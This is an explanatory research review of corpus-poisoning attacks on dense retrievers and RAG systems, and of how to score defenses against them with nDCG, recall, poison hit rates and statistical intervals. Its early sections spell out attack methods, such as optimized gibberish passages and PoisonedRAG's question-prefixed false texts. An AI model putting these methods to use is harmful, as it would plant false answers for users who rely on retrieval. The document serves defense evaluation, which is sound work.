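# The trade-off between poisoning robustness and retrieval quality on standard benchmarks

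## What is corpus poisoning, and what must a defense of the retriever preserve?

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds passages to a searchable collection so that a search system returns them for queries the attacker has chosen. The attacker changes neither the search software nor the user's query. Data poisoning is a different attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training examples. Many collections draw their text from Wikipedia, forums and the open web, so an attacker may need little more than the ability to publish. Operators can keep suspicious passages out of the results, but most ways of doing so also keep out some passages that belong there. Researchers measure both effects on a small number of public benchmarks.

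### Dense retrieval and what it feeds

Most of the research concerns dense retrievers. A dense retriever is a model that turns queries and passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks passages by vector similarity. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, set out a design that much later work follows. One neural network, the passage encoder E_P, maps each passage to a vector of 768 numbers. A second network, E_Q, does the same for the question. The similarity of question q and passage p is the dot product of the two vectors:

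sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training adjusts the encoders so that a question scores higher with a passage that answers it than with other passages. The operator then runs the passage encoder over the whole collection (21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, in these experiments) and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system computes only one new vector, for the question, and returns the k passages whose vectors are most similar to it, called the "top k".

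Older systems such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the query, so they have trouble when the answer is worded differently. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking who the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* is, when the answer is in a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A dense retriever can give "bad guy" and "villain" similar vectors. This flexibility also helps attackers, because the ranking depends only on the vectors. A passage with the right vector ranks high even if it is false or unintelligible to people.

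Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) passes the retrieved texts to a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for a system that joins retrieved passages to the user's input and generates an answer from the combination. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes the form common today, in which the system puts the query and all top-k texts into one prompt. RAG is appealing partly because an operator can update what the system knows by editing the collection, without retraining. However, anyone else who can write to the collection can change what the system knows in the same way.

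Three benchmarks recur in the research. *MS MARCO* (2016) pairs real questions from Bing with 8.8 million passages from web pages. *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) pairs real Google queries with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) combines 18 datasets, including Natural Questions, to test how well retrievers handle subjects and tasks outside their training.

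### Two founding attacks

Before 2023, attacks on text retrieval mostly made small edits to a passage to change its rank for one query or a few. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attempted a harder attack, adding a handful of new passages meant to surface for a broad range of queries the attacker had never seen. They assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the retriever's weights. They grouped similar training queries into clusters and wrote one passage for each cluster, swapping its words until its vector was as similar as possible, on average, to the vectors of those queries. The resulting passages read as gibberish. One for a cluster of basketball questions contained "rookie", "russell" and "bulls" among unrelated fragments.

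They then added the passages to the collection and tested it with queries they had held back. They measured the poison hit rate at 20, the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top 20. The most vulnerable retriever was Contriever, whose training used no labeled question-passage pairs. On Natural Questions, a single poisoned passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of queries, and fifty passages did so for 99.4%. Retrievers with supervised training were less vulnerable. Fifty passages gave a hit rate of 34.3% for ANCE and 18.8% for the version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever trained on Natural Questions alone. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the rate was at least 50% for every single-vector dense retriever they tried. White-box attacks in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also had very uneven success across newer retrievers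 built from large language models.

Passages optimized against Contriever also worked on other collections. Those made with Natural Questions were retrieved for 94.1% of queries in a financial dataset. But the passages had almost no effect on other retrievers, and BM25 returned none of them. They were also gibberish, which would annoy users but has no other obvious benefit to an attacker. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried fixing the opening of each passage as a line of conspiracy-theory misinformation and optimizing only the rest. Ten such passages still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of queries.

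RAG gave attackers a more specific prize, the answer itself. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, whose work appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, had the attacker pick a target question and a false answer to go with it. One of their examples is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", with "Tim Cook" as the answer the attacker wants. They argued that a poisoned passage has to meet two conditions:

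- The retrieval condition: the passage reaches the top k for the target question.
- The generation condition: the passage leads the language model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues checked this with the passage as the model's only context, reasoning that it would then be likely to work alongside other texts too.

A poisoned passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer, and these goals can conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question is very easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two texts. GPT-4 wrote one of about 30 words that supported the false answer, and they put another in front of it to get the passage retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as the text in front, because retrievers favor text similar to the question. With five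 passages for each of 100 target questions added to 2,681,468 clean texts from Natural Questions, this method produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions, a percentage called the answer attack success.

Their comparison with cruder attacks shows how much an attack's success on the two conditions can differ. Each row gives the result on Natural Questions when the attacker adds five texts per question and the system retrieves five.

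| Text added | Share of added texts in the top 5 | Answer attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Optimized gibberish, after Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| The false supporting text alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false text | 96% | 97% |

The gap varies with the dataset. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the false text alone filled the top five almost every time and changed every answer, so the attacker did not need the extra piece. Still, the first two rows show why retrieving poisoned text should not be treated as equivalent to changing the answer.

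Poison that changes no answer can still do damage. The top k has a fixed number of places, so a poisoned passage takes one from another passage. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five passages containing only the query, with no instructions, to SciFact, a BEIR collection of scientific papers. For a small dense retriever, ranking quality (nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant passages near the top) fell from 0.713 to 0.269. The added passages pushed the evidence down the list, or off it, before a language model received anything.

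### Where a defense can intervene

Breaking either condition stops the attacker from getting the chosen answer. Some defenses work on generation, for instance by having the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that this approach assumes the retriever finds plenty of good passages and that each is sufficient on its own. They add that it multiplies the number of compute-intensive model runs. They prefer to defend the retriever, which is usually a much smaller model. Defending the retriever can also keep poisoned passages from displacing good evidence, which later steps can't recover without another search. But a retriever can't directly tell whether a passage is true, so its defender has to look for signs of manipulation, such as an unusual vector or a suspiciously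 exact match, which legitimate passages can also show.

There are four main places to intervene.

- **Retraining the retriever.** Developers can train it to rank altered passages below genuine ones, as Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, did with synthetic fabrications and contradictions; on its own this left an attack success rate of 7.2% at a poison ratio of 10% on Natural Questions.
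- **Changing how passages become vectors.** Pathmanathan and colleagues' RAGPart cuts each passage into fragments and averages the fragments' vectors in various combinations, so that a planted string in one fragment counts for less.
- **Filtering.** The system discards passages that fail some test, such as Zhong and colleagues' suggestion of using a language model to spot improbable strings of words.
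- **Reranking.** The system retrieves candidates as usual and then reorders them by a second score meant to push poison down, the approach of *ProGRank* (2026).

Some methods combine these. RAGMask, the companion to RAGPart, masks short stretches of each candidate document to find those that heavily affect its similarity to the query, removes them, and reranks the candidates by the remaining text. Two different defenses are called RAGuard. The one in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) begins by retrieving more documents than usual.

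### The passages a defense should not lose

Suppose someone asks a search system "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge". An attacker has added a passage that opens with this exact question and then states that cooked rice keeps for three weeks. The collection also holds a food-safety page with the same question as its heading, followed by sound advice to eat the rice within a day. To guard against attacks like PoisonedRAG, the operator installs a filter that discards any passage containing nearly all of the query's words. The filter removes both passages, leaving the user with a page about rice cookers and another about fridge temperatures. It would have removed the food-safety page even without an attack.

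Retrieval quality on untouched queries matters most to an operator, since an ordinary system will presumably handle far more of them than poisoned ones. Clean quality is the retrieval quality on an unpoisoned corpus, and a defense's quality loss is the drop in clean quality when the operator turns the defense on.

Sung and colleagues tested a case very close to the rice example. Their filter rejected passages that covered at least 95% of the query's words, with rarer words counting for more. They ran it on a hybrid of BM25 and an older vector method, not on a modern dense retriever. The filter removed every poisoned passage containing the full query. Clean nDCG@10 fell modestly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but dropped by about half on NFCorpus, a medical collection, from 0.267 to 0.134. A likely reason is that NFCorpus queries are shorter. After common words are removed, they have only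 two or three usable terms on average, compared with about eight for SciFact, and a legitimate passage can easily contain all of two or three words. The benchmarks may also make the effect larger. Thakur and colleagues warn that some BEIR datasets favor word matching, because their makers used word-matching systems to help decide which passages to label. On such datasets, a filter on shared words will tend to reject the passages that count as relevant.

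A defense can preserve much more retrieval quality when it targets a trait that clean passages rarely have. Zhong and colleagues found that the passages optimized in their own attack had unusually long vectors. No single passage can point toward many different queries at once, but a longer vector can make up for this because a dot product depends on length as well as direction. Capping the length of every passage vector at 1.75 cut the poison hit rate on Contriever from 99.4% to 0.6%, while clean top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Ignoring length altogether brought the hit rate to zero and accuracy down to 49.8%. The cap looks worthwhile against that attack. It seems less promising against PoisonedRAG, where a passage that starts with the target question already points toward that query and depends less on a long vector.

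Legitimate passages also help defend against poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues tested the simple form of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions in their own set-up, the answer attack success rate was 62%. It fell to 11% when they expanded the collection with more texts that gave the correct answer. Fewer poisoned texts were retrieved, and the ones retrieved appeared alongside more correct evidence. So a filter that removes good passages along with bad ones may lose some protection as well as some search quality, because any poisoned text it misses has less correct evidence to counter it.

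## How are retrieval quality and poisoning scored?

To measure a defense's trade-off, researchers need one score for the quality of the search results and another for the poison in them. The choice of scores matters because the same attack can cut one standard quality score by more than half and barely change another, and the same answer can count as a successful attack under one rule and a failed attack under another.

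### Measures of retrieval quality

Every benchmark comes with relevance judgments, a record of which passages people marked as relevant to each query. Researchers score a retriever's top k results against that record for each query, then average the scores.

The simplest measure is whether the top k contains at least one relevant passage. Pathmanathan and colleagues call the share of queries that pass this test the success rate, while Sung and colleagues call it evidence availability. Recall gives partial credit when a query has several relevant passages:

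recall@k = (relevant passages in the top k) / (all passages judged relevant to the query)

Neither measure depends on the order of the passages within the top k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) does, though only through the first relevant passage:

MRR@k = average over queries of 1 / (rank of the first relevant passage), counting 0 if the top k has none

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives credit for every relevant passage in the top k, and more credit the higher it stands. *LaPraDoR* (2022), which introduced a dense retriever, gives the formula for datasets where a passage is either relevant or not:

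DCG@k = r₁/log₂(2) + r₂/log₂(3) + … + r_k/log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

Here r_i is 1 if the passage at rank i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. IDCG@k is the DCG of the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. A relevant passage adds 1 to the DCG at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. In datasets that grade relevance on several levels, r_i can be larger for more relevant passages.

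Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 for BEIR because they wanted one measure for all 18 datasets. Recall ignores rank, and MRR can't use graded judgments. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) lists recall@100 as a secondary measure. The MS MARCO passage leaderboard uses MRR@10, so a researcher who tests a defense on BEIR and MS MARCO may report the loss of retrieval quality in two different metrics.

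### One query under attack

Suppose a query has one relevant passage, which the retriever ranks first. If an attacker adds five poisoned passages and all five rank above it, the relevant passage falls to rank 6. The query's nDCG@10 drops to 1/log₂(7), or 0.356, but its Recall@10 is still 1. The table adds a second query, whose relevant passage falls from rank 7 to rank 12 when the same five poisoned passages rank above it.

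| Measure | Rank 1, clean | Rank 6, attacked | Rank 7, clean | Rank 12, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 1 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank at 10 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Recall@10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall@5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one relevant in top 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the drop in nDCG under the attack comes from queries the retriever had answered best. Recall@10 falls only on queries where the evidence already ranked low.

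Sung and colleagues found the same split on SciFact. They gave each query five poisoned passages, each containing the full query, and searched with BM25. Mean nDCG@10 fell from 0.662 to 0.255, but recall@10 fell only from 0.781 to 0.718. Recall fell less because the top ten still had room for the five best clean passages alongside an average of 5.00 poisoned ones. Sung and colleagues had frozen BM25's word statistics, so the clean passages kept their order, and recall@10 under this attack therefore equals recall@5 on the clean corpus. The share of queries with any evidence in the top ten fell from 80% to 74%, a drop of 18 of the 300 queries.

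Whether nDCG or recall@10 better describes the harm depends on how the results are used. Someone reading down the page sees five bad passages first, and nDCG reflects that. A RAG system that passes ten passages to a language model still includes the evidence in most cases, so recall@10 may be the better measure. But many RAG experiments pass on only five, and recall@10 can then hide a complete loss of evidence. A sensible k for recall is the number of passages the language model will receive.

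None of these measures penalizes a poisoned passage more than other irrelevant text. A poisoned passage has no relevance judgment, so it counts as a zero and affects quality scores only through the ranks it takes up.

Readers should also check whether a loss is absolute or relative. The fall from 0.662 to 0.255 is an absolute loss of 0.407 and a relative loss of 61.5%. If a defense lowers the score by 0.02, that is about 3% of SciFact's clean score under BM25, but it would be about 14% on a dataset with a clean score of 0.14.

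### The benchmarks and their missing judgments

The datasets used most often in poisoning research differ greatly in size, but most have very few relevant passages per query. These figures come from Thakur and colleagues.

| Dataset | Passages | Queries | Relevant passages per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 1.2 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 7,405 | 2.0 |
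| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 648 | 2.6 |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 300 | 1.1 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 3,633 | 323 | 38.2 |

BEIR's version of Natural Questions is much smaller than the Wikipedia index that Karpukhin and colleagues searched, so results reported under the same dataset name may come from different collections.

With about one relevant passage per query, recall@k is almost the same as the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top k. NFCorpus is the exception in the table. An NFCorpus query with 38 relevant passages can't score above 10/38, or 0.26, on recall@10. In Sung and colleagues' clean test, BM25 found at least one relevant passage for 67.8% of NFCorpus queries, but its recall@10 was 0.146.

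MS MARCO has few passages marked as relevant, partly because of how its makers labeled them. Bing retrieved documents for each query, software extracted ten candidate passages, and an assessor picked out a passage containing an answer. Nobody asked the assessors to find every such passage, or the best one. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, report that 6,590 of the 6,980 queries have exactly one labeled passage. They ran a neural ranking system on all the queries, and it ranked an unlabeled passage first for 5,112 of them. Crowdworkers who compared that passage with the labeled one preferred the ranker's choice in 2,996 cases, or 59%.

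This makes a small loss of clean quality hard to interpret. Suppose a defense swaps the top two passages for a query, and both answer it equally well, but only the one originally ranked first is labeled. nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.631 and reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5, although a user would notice no difference. The error can also go the other way. If a filter deletes a good unlabeled passage, the score doesn't fall, and it may rise if that passage ranked above the labeled one. Averaging over thousands of queries reduces the random part of this error, but it doesn't help if a defense consistently favors unlabeled passages.

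There's good evidence that such consistent bias occurs between retrievers. Scoring software treats any passage without a judgment as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the coronavirus, Thakur and colleagues found that annotators had not judged 14.4% of the top-ten results from the dense retriever ANCE, against 6.4% of those from BM25. The two retrievers had scored about the same, with an nDCG@10 of 0.654 for ANCE and 0.656 for BM25. After Thakur and colleagues judged the 980 missing query-passage pairs themselves, ANCE's score rose to 0.735 and BM25's to only 0.668.

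The problem probably gets worse as retrievers improve. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) examined questions from multi-turn conversations where none of the top five passages was labeled relevant, and used a language model to check whether those passages contained the answer anyway. The model found the answer in 28% of these apparent misses for the weakest of four retrievers, which had an nDCG@10 of 0.18, and in 72% for the strongest, which had an nDCG@10 of 0.59.

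Kochergin and Konovalov tested whether the judging model was too lenient by giving the passages from the disputed cases to a small language model. For the three retrievers they checked, it answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% when it had no passages. The effect may differ in size on MS MARCO or Natural Questions, since many of the unlabeled answers were in passages that the dataset's makers had gathered as near-misses for the same question. The effect also appeared, though more weakly, on a second benchmark that had no such passages.

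This suggests that a defense that changes every passage's vector is harder to score fairly than one that removes a handful of passages, because it can retrieve many more unjudged passages. Researchers could check whether this affects the score by judging the passages that enter or leave the top ten when they switch the defense on, which is much less work than judging the whole collection.

### How many queries does a small loss need?

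Many experiments on poisoned RAG use 100 queries per dataset. That's enough to show that an attack works, but far too few to measure a small loss of quality on unpoisoned data.

Say a retriever finds a relevant passage for 80 of 100 queries. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n queries is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 80% plus or minus 7.8 percentage points. Suppose the defense brings the figure down to 77%. The two intervals overlap almost completely.

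Comparing the same queries with the defense off and on is more precise, because most results will be the same both times and only the changes matter. Suppose that, out of 100 queries, the defense loses the evidence for five and recovers it for two, a net loss of three points. Each query's difference is −1, 0 or +1. The variance of those differences is the share of queries that changed minus the square of the average change, or 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691. The standard error is √(0.0691/100) = 0.026, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −8.2 to +2.2 points, so the defense might hurt retrieval substantially or improve it slightly. If the same proportions held over all 3,452 Natural Questions queries, the interval would narrow to between −3.9 and −2.1 points. An 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size would require about 600 queries.

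The calculation is less tidy for nDCG, where a query can change by any amount. Researchers therefore often use the paired bootstrap:

1. For each query, subtract the score with the defense off from the score with it on.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from these differences, with replacement, so that some queries appear twice and others not at all.
3. Record the average of the new sample, and repeat the draw many times.
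4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

Sung and colleagues resampled queries in this way to compare different kinds of poison, and Kochergin and Konovalov used 1,000 draws for their comparisons. The method assumes the units it resamples are independent, which isn't always true of queries. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran 100 queries on each of two datasets, but groups of ten queries shared poisoned passages, so they resampled whole groups.

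Their intervals show how much 100 queries can establish. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage per query, an adapted defense called KeywordAgg cut the share of answers containing the attacker's target by 22 points, with an interval from 15 to 28, which is clearly a real effect. On HotpotQA, an adapted TrustRAG defense changed that share by 0 points, with an interval from −12 to 13. Attacks and defenses often move poisoning scores by tens of points, but the losses in quality that operators would want to know about may be only two or three points. A test of 100 queries can therefore establish that a defense works while leaving the size of any such loss almost unknown.

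The clean results in *ProGRank* are too noisy to show whether the defense changes the accuracy of clean answers. The experiments sampled 100 queries per dataset and used 80 of them to test generated answers. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers was 0.175 ± 0.035 without a defense and 0.225 ± 0.106 with ProGRank.

If a defense doesn't change the score on any of 100 sampled queries, it could still harm up to 3% of all queries, since a sample of 100 would miss a problem that common about 5% of the time. The bootstrap interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty. Every difference in the sample is zero, so every resampled average is zero and the interval has no width.

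Some researchers repeat an attack with several random seeds to measure how much the results depend on random choices in constructing the poison. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. With ten poisoned passages on MS MARCO, Contriever returned poison for an average of 49.0% of queries, with a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points. A careful comparison would also account for variation due to the choice of test queries, which this standard deviation doesn't measure.

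There's often little reason to sample queries when measuring retrieval quality. Running a language model on thousands of queries takes a lot of computation, but nDCG needs only the retriever, so computing it for the full test set takes little unless the defense adds a lot.

### Measures of poisoning

The most common retrieval measure is the poison hit rate at k, the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top k. Zhong and colleagues introduced it for corpus poisoning under the name "attack success rate", and Pathmanathan and colleagues use that name too. *ProGRank* pairs it with poison recall:

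poison recall@k = (the query's poisoned passages in the top k) / (all poisoned passages added for the query)

A defense that keeps out four of five poisoned passages lowers poison recall from 1 to 0.2 but leaves the hit rate at 1. How much this helps depends on how many poisoned passages it takes to change the language model's answer. Dahal and Xiong tested this on Natural Questions with five PoisonedRAG passages per query. The attacker's target appeared in 92 of 100 answers, and when they kept only one poisoned passage at a time, a single passage was enough to produce it in 91 of those 92 cases. Against that attack, letting in one poisoned passage is nearly as bad as letting in five, so the hit rate seems more informative. Poison recall is more useful for tracking how much evidence the poison displaces.

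When a corpus contains poisoned passages aimed at many queries, the retriever can return a passage written for one query in response to another. Sung and colleagues therefore report two hit rates. Target exposure counts only poison written for the current query, while any-poison exposure counts all poison. In one of their tests with a heavily poisoned corpus, target exposure was 80.5% and any-poison exposure was 96.6%.

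Sung and colleagues also combine evidence and poison in a single strict measure, safe retrieval reliability. A query passes only if the top ten contains at least one relevant passage and no poison of any kind. When they attacked their hybrid retriever on SciFact, 54.7% of queries had both evidence and poison in the top ten, and 45.3% had poison but no evidence. Safe retrieval reliability was therefore zero, even though more than half of the queries still had evidence a language model could use. They caution against reading the measure as the chance of a correct answer. The breakdown into evidence with poison, evidence alone, poison alone and neither is more useful than the single figure.

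Answer attack success, the share of queries that get the attacker's answer, is also commonly called the attack success rate, so a reader has to check whether a table is about passages or answers. Even among researchers who score answers, the rules vary:

- Dahal and Xiong count an attack as successful under string matching if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response.
- *ProGRank* has a stricter string rule, under which the response must contain the attacker's answer and must not contain the correct one.
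- Both also use a language model as a judge, to decide whether the response actually supports the attacker's answer.

The choice of scoring method can change whether a defense appears to work. Dahal and Xiong took HotpotQA answers generated with one poisoned passage per query and scored them twice. String matching found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 responses both with no defense and with TrustRAG. According to the judge, the model endorsed the attacker's answer 35 times without the defense and 11 times with it. Much of the gap came from responses that mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. A manual check found this in 14 of the 20 responses where the answer appeared with TrustRAG but not without it.

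The judge isn't fully reliable either. In a blind comparison, it matched the human labels on 64 of the 69 responses where it gave a definite yes or no about endorsement, but it was uncertain about another 26. Responses it is uncertain about don't count as endorsements, so a low score can partly reflect vague answers.

String matching also counts errors that the poison didn't cause. On HotpotQA, 17 of 100 answers contained the attacker's target before Dahal and Xiong added any poisoned passages. With five poisoned passages per query, 96 answers contained it, but 79 of those were new, so an attack success rate of 96% would overstate the poison's effect.

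### One list, scored every way

Take the query from before, "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge". Three passages in the collection have relevant labels. The attacker has added five poisoned passages for this query, all giving three weeks as the answer, and others for a question about cooked chicken. The retriever returns this top ten:

- Ranks 1, 2 and 6 are poisoned passages about rice.
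- Rank 5 is a poisoned passage about chicken.
- Ranks 3 and 8 are labeled as relevant.
- Ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10 have no label and no poison.

The two relevant passages in the list contribute 1/log₂(4) = 0.5 and 1/log₂(9) = 0.315 to the DCG, for a total of 0.815. The best possible list would have all three relevant passages at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 2.131. So nDCG@10 is 0.815/2.131, or 0.383.

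Now suppose the operator switches on a filter that removes all five poisoned passages about rice but misses the one about chicken. The relevant passages move up to ranks 1 and 5, the chicken passage to rank 3, and three harmless, irrelevant passages fill the empty ranks at the bottom.

| Measure | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.383 | 0.651 |
| Reciprocal rank at 10 | 0.333 | 1 |
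| Recall@10 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| At least one relevant in top 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Target exposure at 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Any-poison exposure at 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison recall@10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safe retrieval reliability | 0 | 0 |

The filter succeeds completely as measured by target exposure but shows no benefit on safe retrieval reliability. Both scores are correct, though a passage about chicken seems unlikely to change the answer about rice.

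With the filter off, the language model might receive the top five passages and reply, "Cooked rice keeps for one day, although some pages claim three weeks." The attack succeeds under Dahal and Xiong's string rule because the reply contains "three weeks". It fails under ProGRank's string rule because the reply also contains the correct answer, "one day". A competent judge would also mark the attack as a failure.

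### The four measurements behind a trade-off

To claim that a defense trades retrieval quality for safety, a researcher has to measure the system with and without the defense, on both a clean corpus and a poisoned one. The queries, retriever, poison and k should stay the same throughout. In an invented example that continues the earlier calculation, the undefended system ranks the relevant passage 1st on the clean corpus and 6th under attack. The defense blocks all the poison but ranks the relevant passage 2nd on both corpora.

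| nDCG@10 (poison hit at 10) | Defense off | Defense on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 1 (0) | 0.631 (0) |
| Poisoned corpus | 0.356 (1) | 0.631 (0) |

The top row shows that the defense lowers retrieval quality by 0.369, and the bottom row shows that it reduces the poison hit from 1 to 0. All four cells are needed to evaluate the defense. Without the undefended result on the poisoned corpus, for instance, a low hit rate may only mean that the attack never worked. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, the GTE retriever returned no optimized poison in any white-box test, so any defense added to it would appear to block that attack completely.

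The table also shows why quality under attack can't stand in for clean quality. The rise in nDCG from 0.356 to 0.631 in the bottom row combines two effects. The defense wins back places from poisoned passages, but it also harms the ranking of good ones. The first effect is usually large enough to hide the second. On SciFact, for example, Sung and colleagues' word-overlap filter raised nDCG@10 under attack from 0.183 to 0.440, even though it lowered the clean score by 0.025.

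How the two rows balance out depends on how often attacks happen. If a share a of all queries is under attack, the average change in quality is

(1 − a) × (change on the clean corpus) + a × (change on the poisoned corpus)

In the invented case, the defense raises average nDCG only if attackers have poisoned more than 57% of queries. For Sung and colleagues' filter on SciFact, the break-even point is about 9%. An operator might reasonably accept a defense even if far fewer queries are poisoned, since nDCG doesn't measure the harm of a false answer.

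The same design works for answers, and it can reveal failures that a single success rate would hide. Dahal and Xiong record whether the answer to each query contains the attacker's target in each of the four conditions. Under attack, "prevention" (P) is the share of queries where the defense removes the target, and "introduction" (J) is the share where it adds the target, so the net reduction is N = P − J. Without an attack, H is the increase in target answers when the defense is on.

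In the HotpotQA test, string matching gave TrustRAG a P of 20 and a J of 20, so N was zero. A report that counted only prevented attacks would show it stopping 20 of 60, or a third. H was 12 points, so the defense produced more target answers even with no poison present, though some of these may again have been mentions that the model rejected. Dahal and Xiong also calculate N + H, which measures how much the defense narrows the gap between poisoned and clean results. TrustRAG's seemingly good score of 12 on this measure came entirely from worse clean results.

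Another test, with 200 clean queries per dataset, was meant to measure whether TrustRAG kept clean answers correct. The judge reached no verdict on 147 of the 200 HotpotQA responses and 139 of the 200 Natural Questions responses. The defense clearly reduces endorsement of the attacker's answer, but how many correct answers it loses on clean queries is still unknown.

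## How much poison is added, and relative to what?

Published poison rates range from less than 0.001% to nearly 50%. They are a poor guide to how much damage an attack does, partly because researchers use different denominators. If an attacker adds five passages aimed at a single question in Natural Questions, for example, the poison's share depends on what those passages are counted against.

| Compared with | Arithmetic | Poison's share |
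|---|---|---|
| All passages in the collection | 5 / (2,681,468 + 5) | 0.0002% |
| A pool of 50 clean candidates | 5 / (50 + 5) | 9.1% |
| The passages judged relevant to the question | 5 / (1.2 + 5) | 81% |
| The places in a top 5 | 5 / 5 | 100% |

The third row uses the dataset's average of 1.2 relevant passages per question, and the fourth assumes that every poisoned passage reaches the top five.

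The first figure, the poison-to-corpus ratio, matters to an operator who spot-checks for poison, since someone who read 100,000 passages at random would still miss all five poisoned passages about 83% of the time. But a user or a language model gets only the top few results, so the last two figures better indicate how the attack can affect an answer.

### Budgets in published tests

The ratio of poisoned to clean passages depends on how many passages the attacker adds and how much of the collection the researchers index. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searched all 2,681,468 passages and added five for each of 100 questions. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) worked mainly with a sample of about 361,000 passages and added one for each of 3,452 queries. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also added one passage per question, but the only clean passages in its index were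 the 115 to 127, depending on the sample, that the benchmark links to its 100 questions.

| Test | Source | Arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passages for all of Natural Questions | *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* | 10 / (2,681,468 + 10) | 0.0004% |
| 50 passages for all of Natural Questions | the same | 50 / (2,681,468 + 50) | 0.0019% |
| Five for each of 100 questions, full collection | Chen, Wei and colleagues | 500 / (2,681,468 + 500) | 0.019% |
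| Five for one SciFact query | Sung and colleagues | 5 / (5,183 + 5) | 0.10% |
| One for each of 3,452 queries, sampled collection | Qian | 3,452 / 361,000 | 0.96% |
| Five beside 50 clean passages | *ProGRank* | 5 / (50 + 5) | 9.1% |
| Five for each of 300 SciFact queries | Sung and colleagues | 1,500 / (5,183 + 1,500) | 22.45% |
| 50 to 300 poisoned records out of 1,000 | Kumar and colleagues | 50 / 1,000 to 300 / 1,000 | 5–30% |
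| One for each of 100 questions, tiny index | Lu and colleagues | 100 / (127 + 100) to 100 / (115 + 100) | 44–47% |

Two attacks with the same poisoning ratio can have different targets. Zhong and colleagues' largest attack added 500 passages to Natural Questions, intended to be retrieved for queries the attackers had never seen. Chen, Wei and colleagues also added 500 passages to that collection, but each one targeted a known question.

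Such attacks differ much more in the number of poisoned passages per query than in the share of the corpus they poison. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* uses a larger budget of 50 passages, or one for every 69 of the 3,452 test queries in BEIR's Natural Questions. That is a tenth of Chen, Wei and colleagues' budget relative to the corpus, but only about 1/345 of it per query. Yet those 50 passages reached the top 20 for 94.8% of queries on Contriever, up from 78.8% with ten passages. On Qwen3, a retriever built from a large language model, the same increase raised the hit rate only from 1.3% to 5.2%.

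Which of two attacks looks heavier can depend on whether the poison is compared with the whole corpus or with the relevant passages. Pathmanathan and colleagues gave the attacker three documents per query on both Natural Questions and FiQA. The attack on FiQA looks far heavier as a share of the corpus, because FiQA is about 47 times smaller. The attack on Natural Questions is heavier relative to the relevant passages. Its queries have only 1.2 relevant passages on average, compared with 2.6 for FiQA, so the attacker adds 2.5 poisoned documents per relevant passage on Natural Questions and about 1.2 on FiQA.

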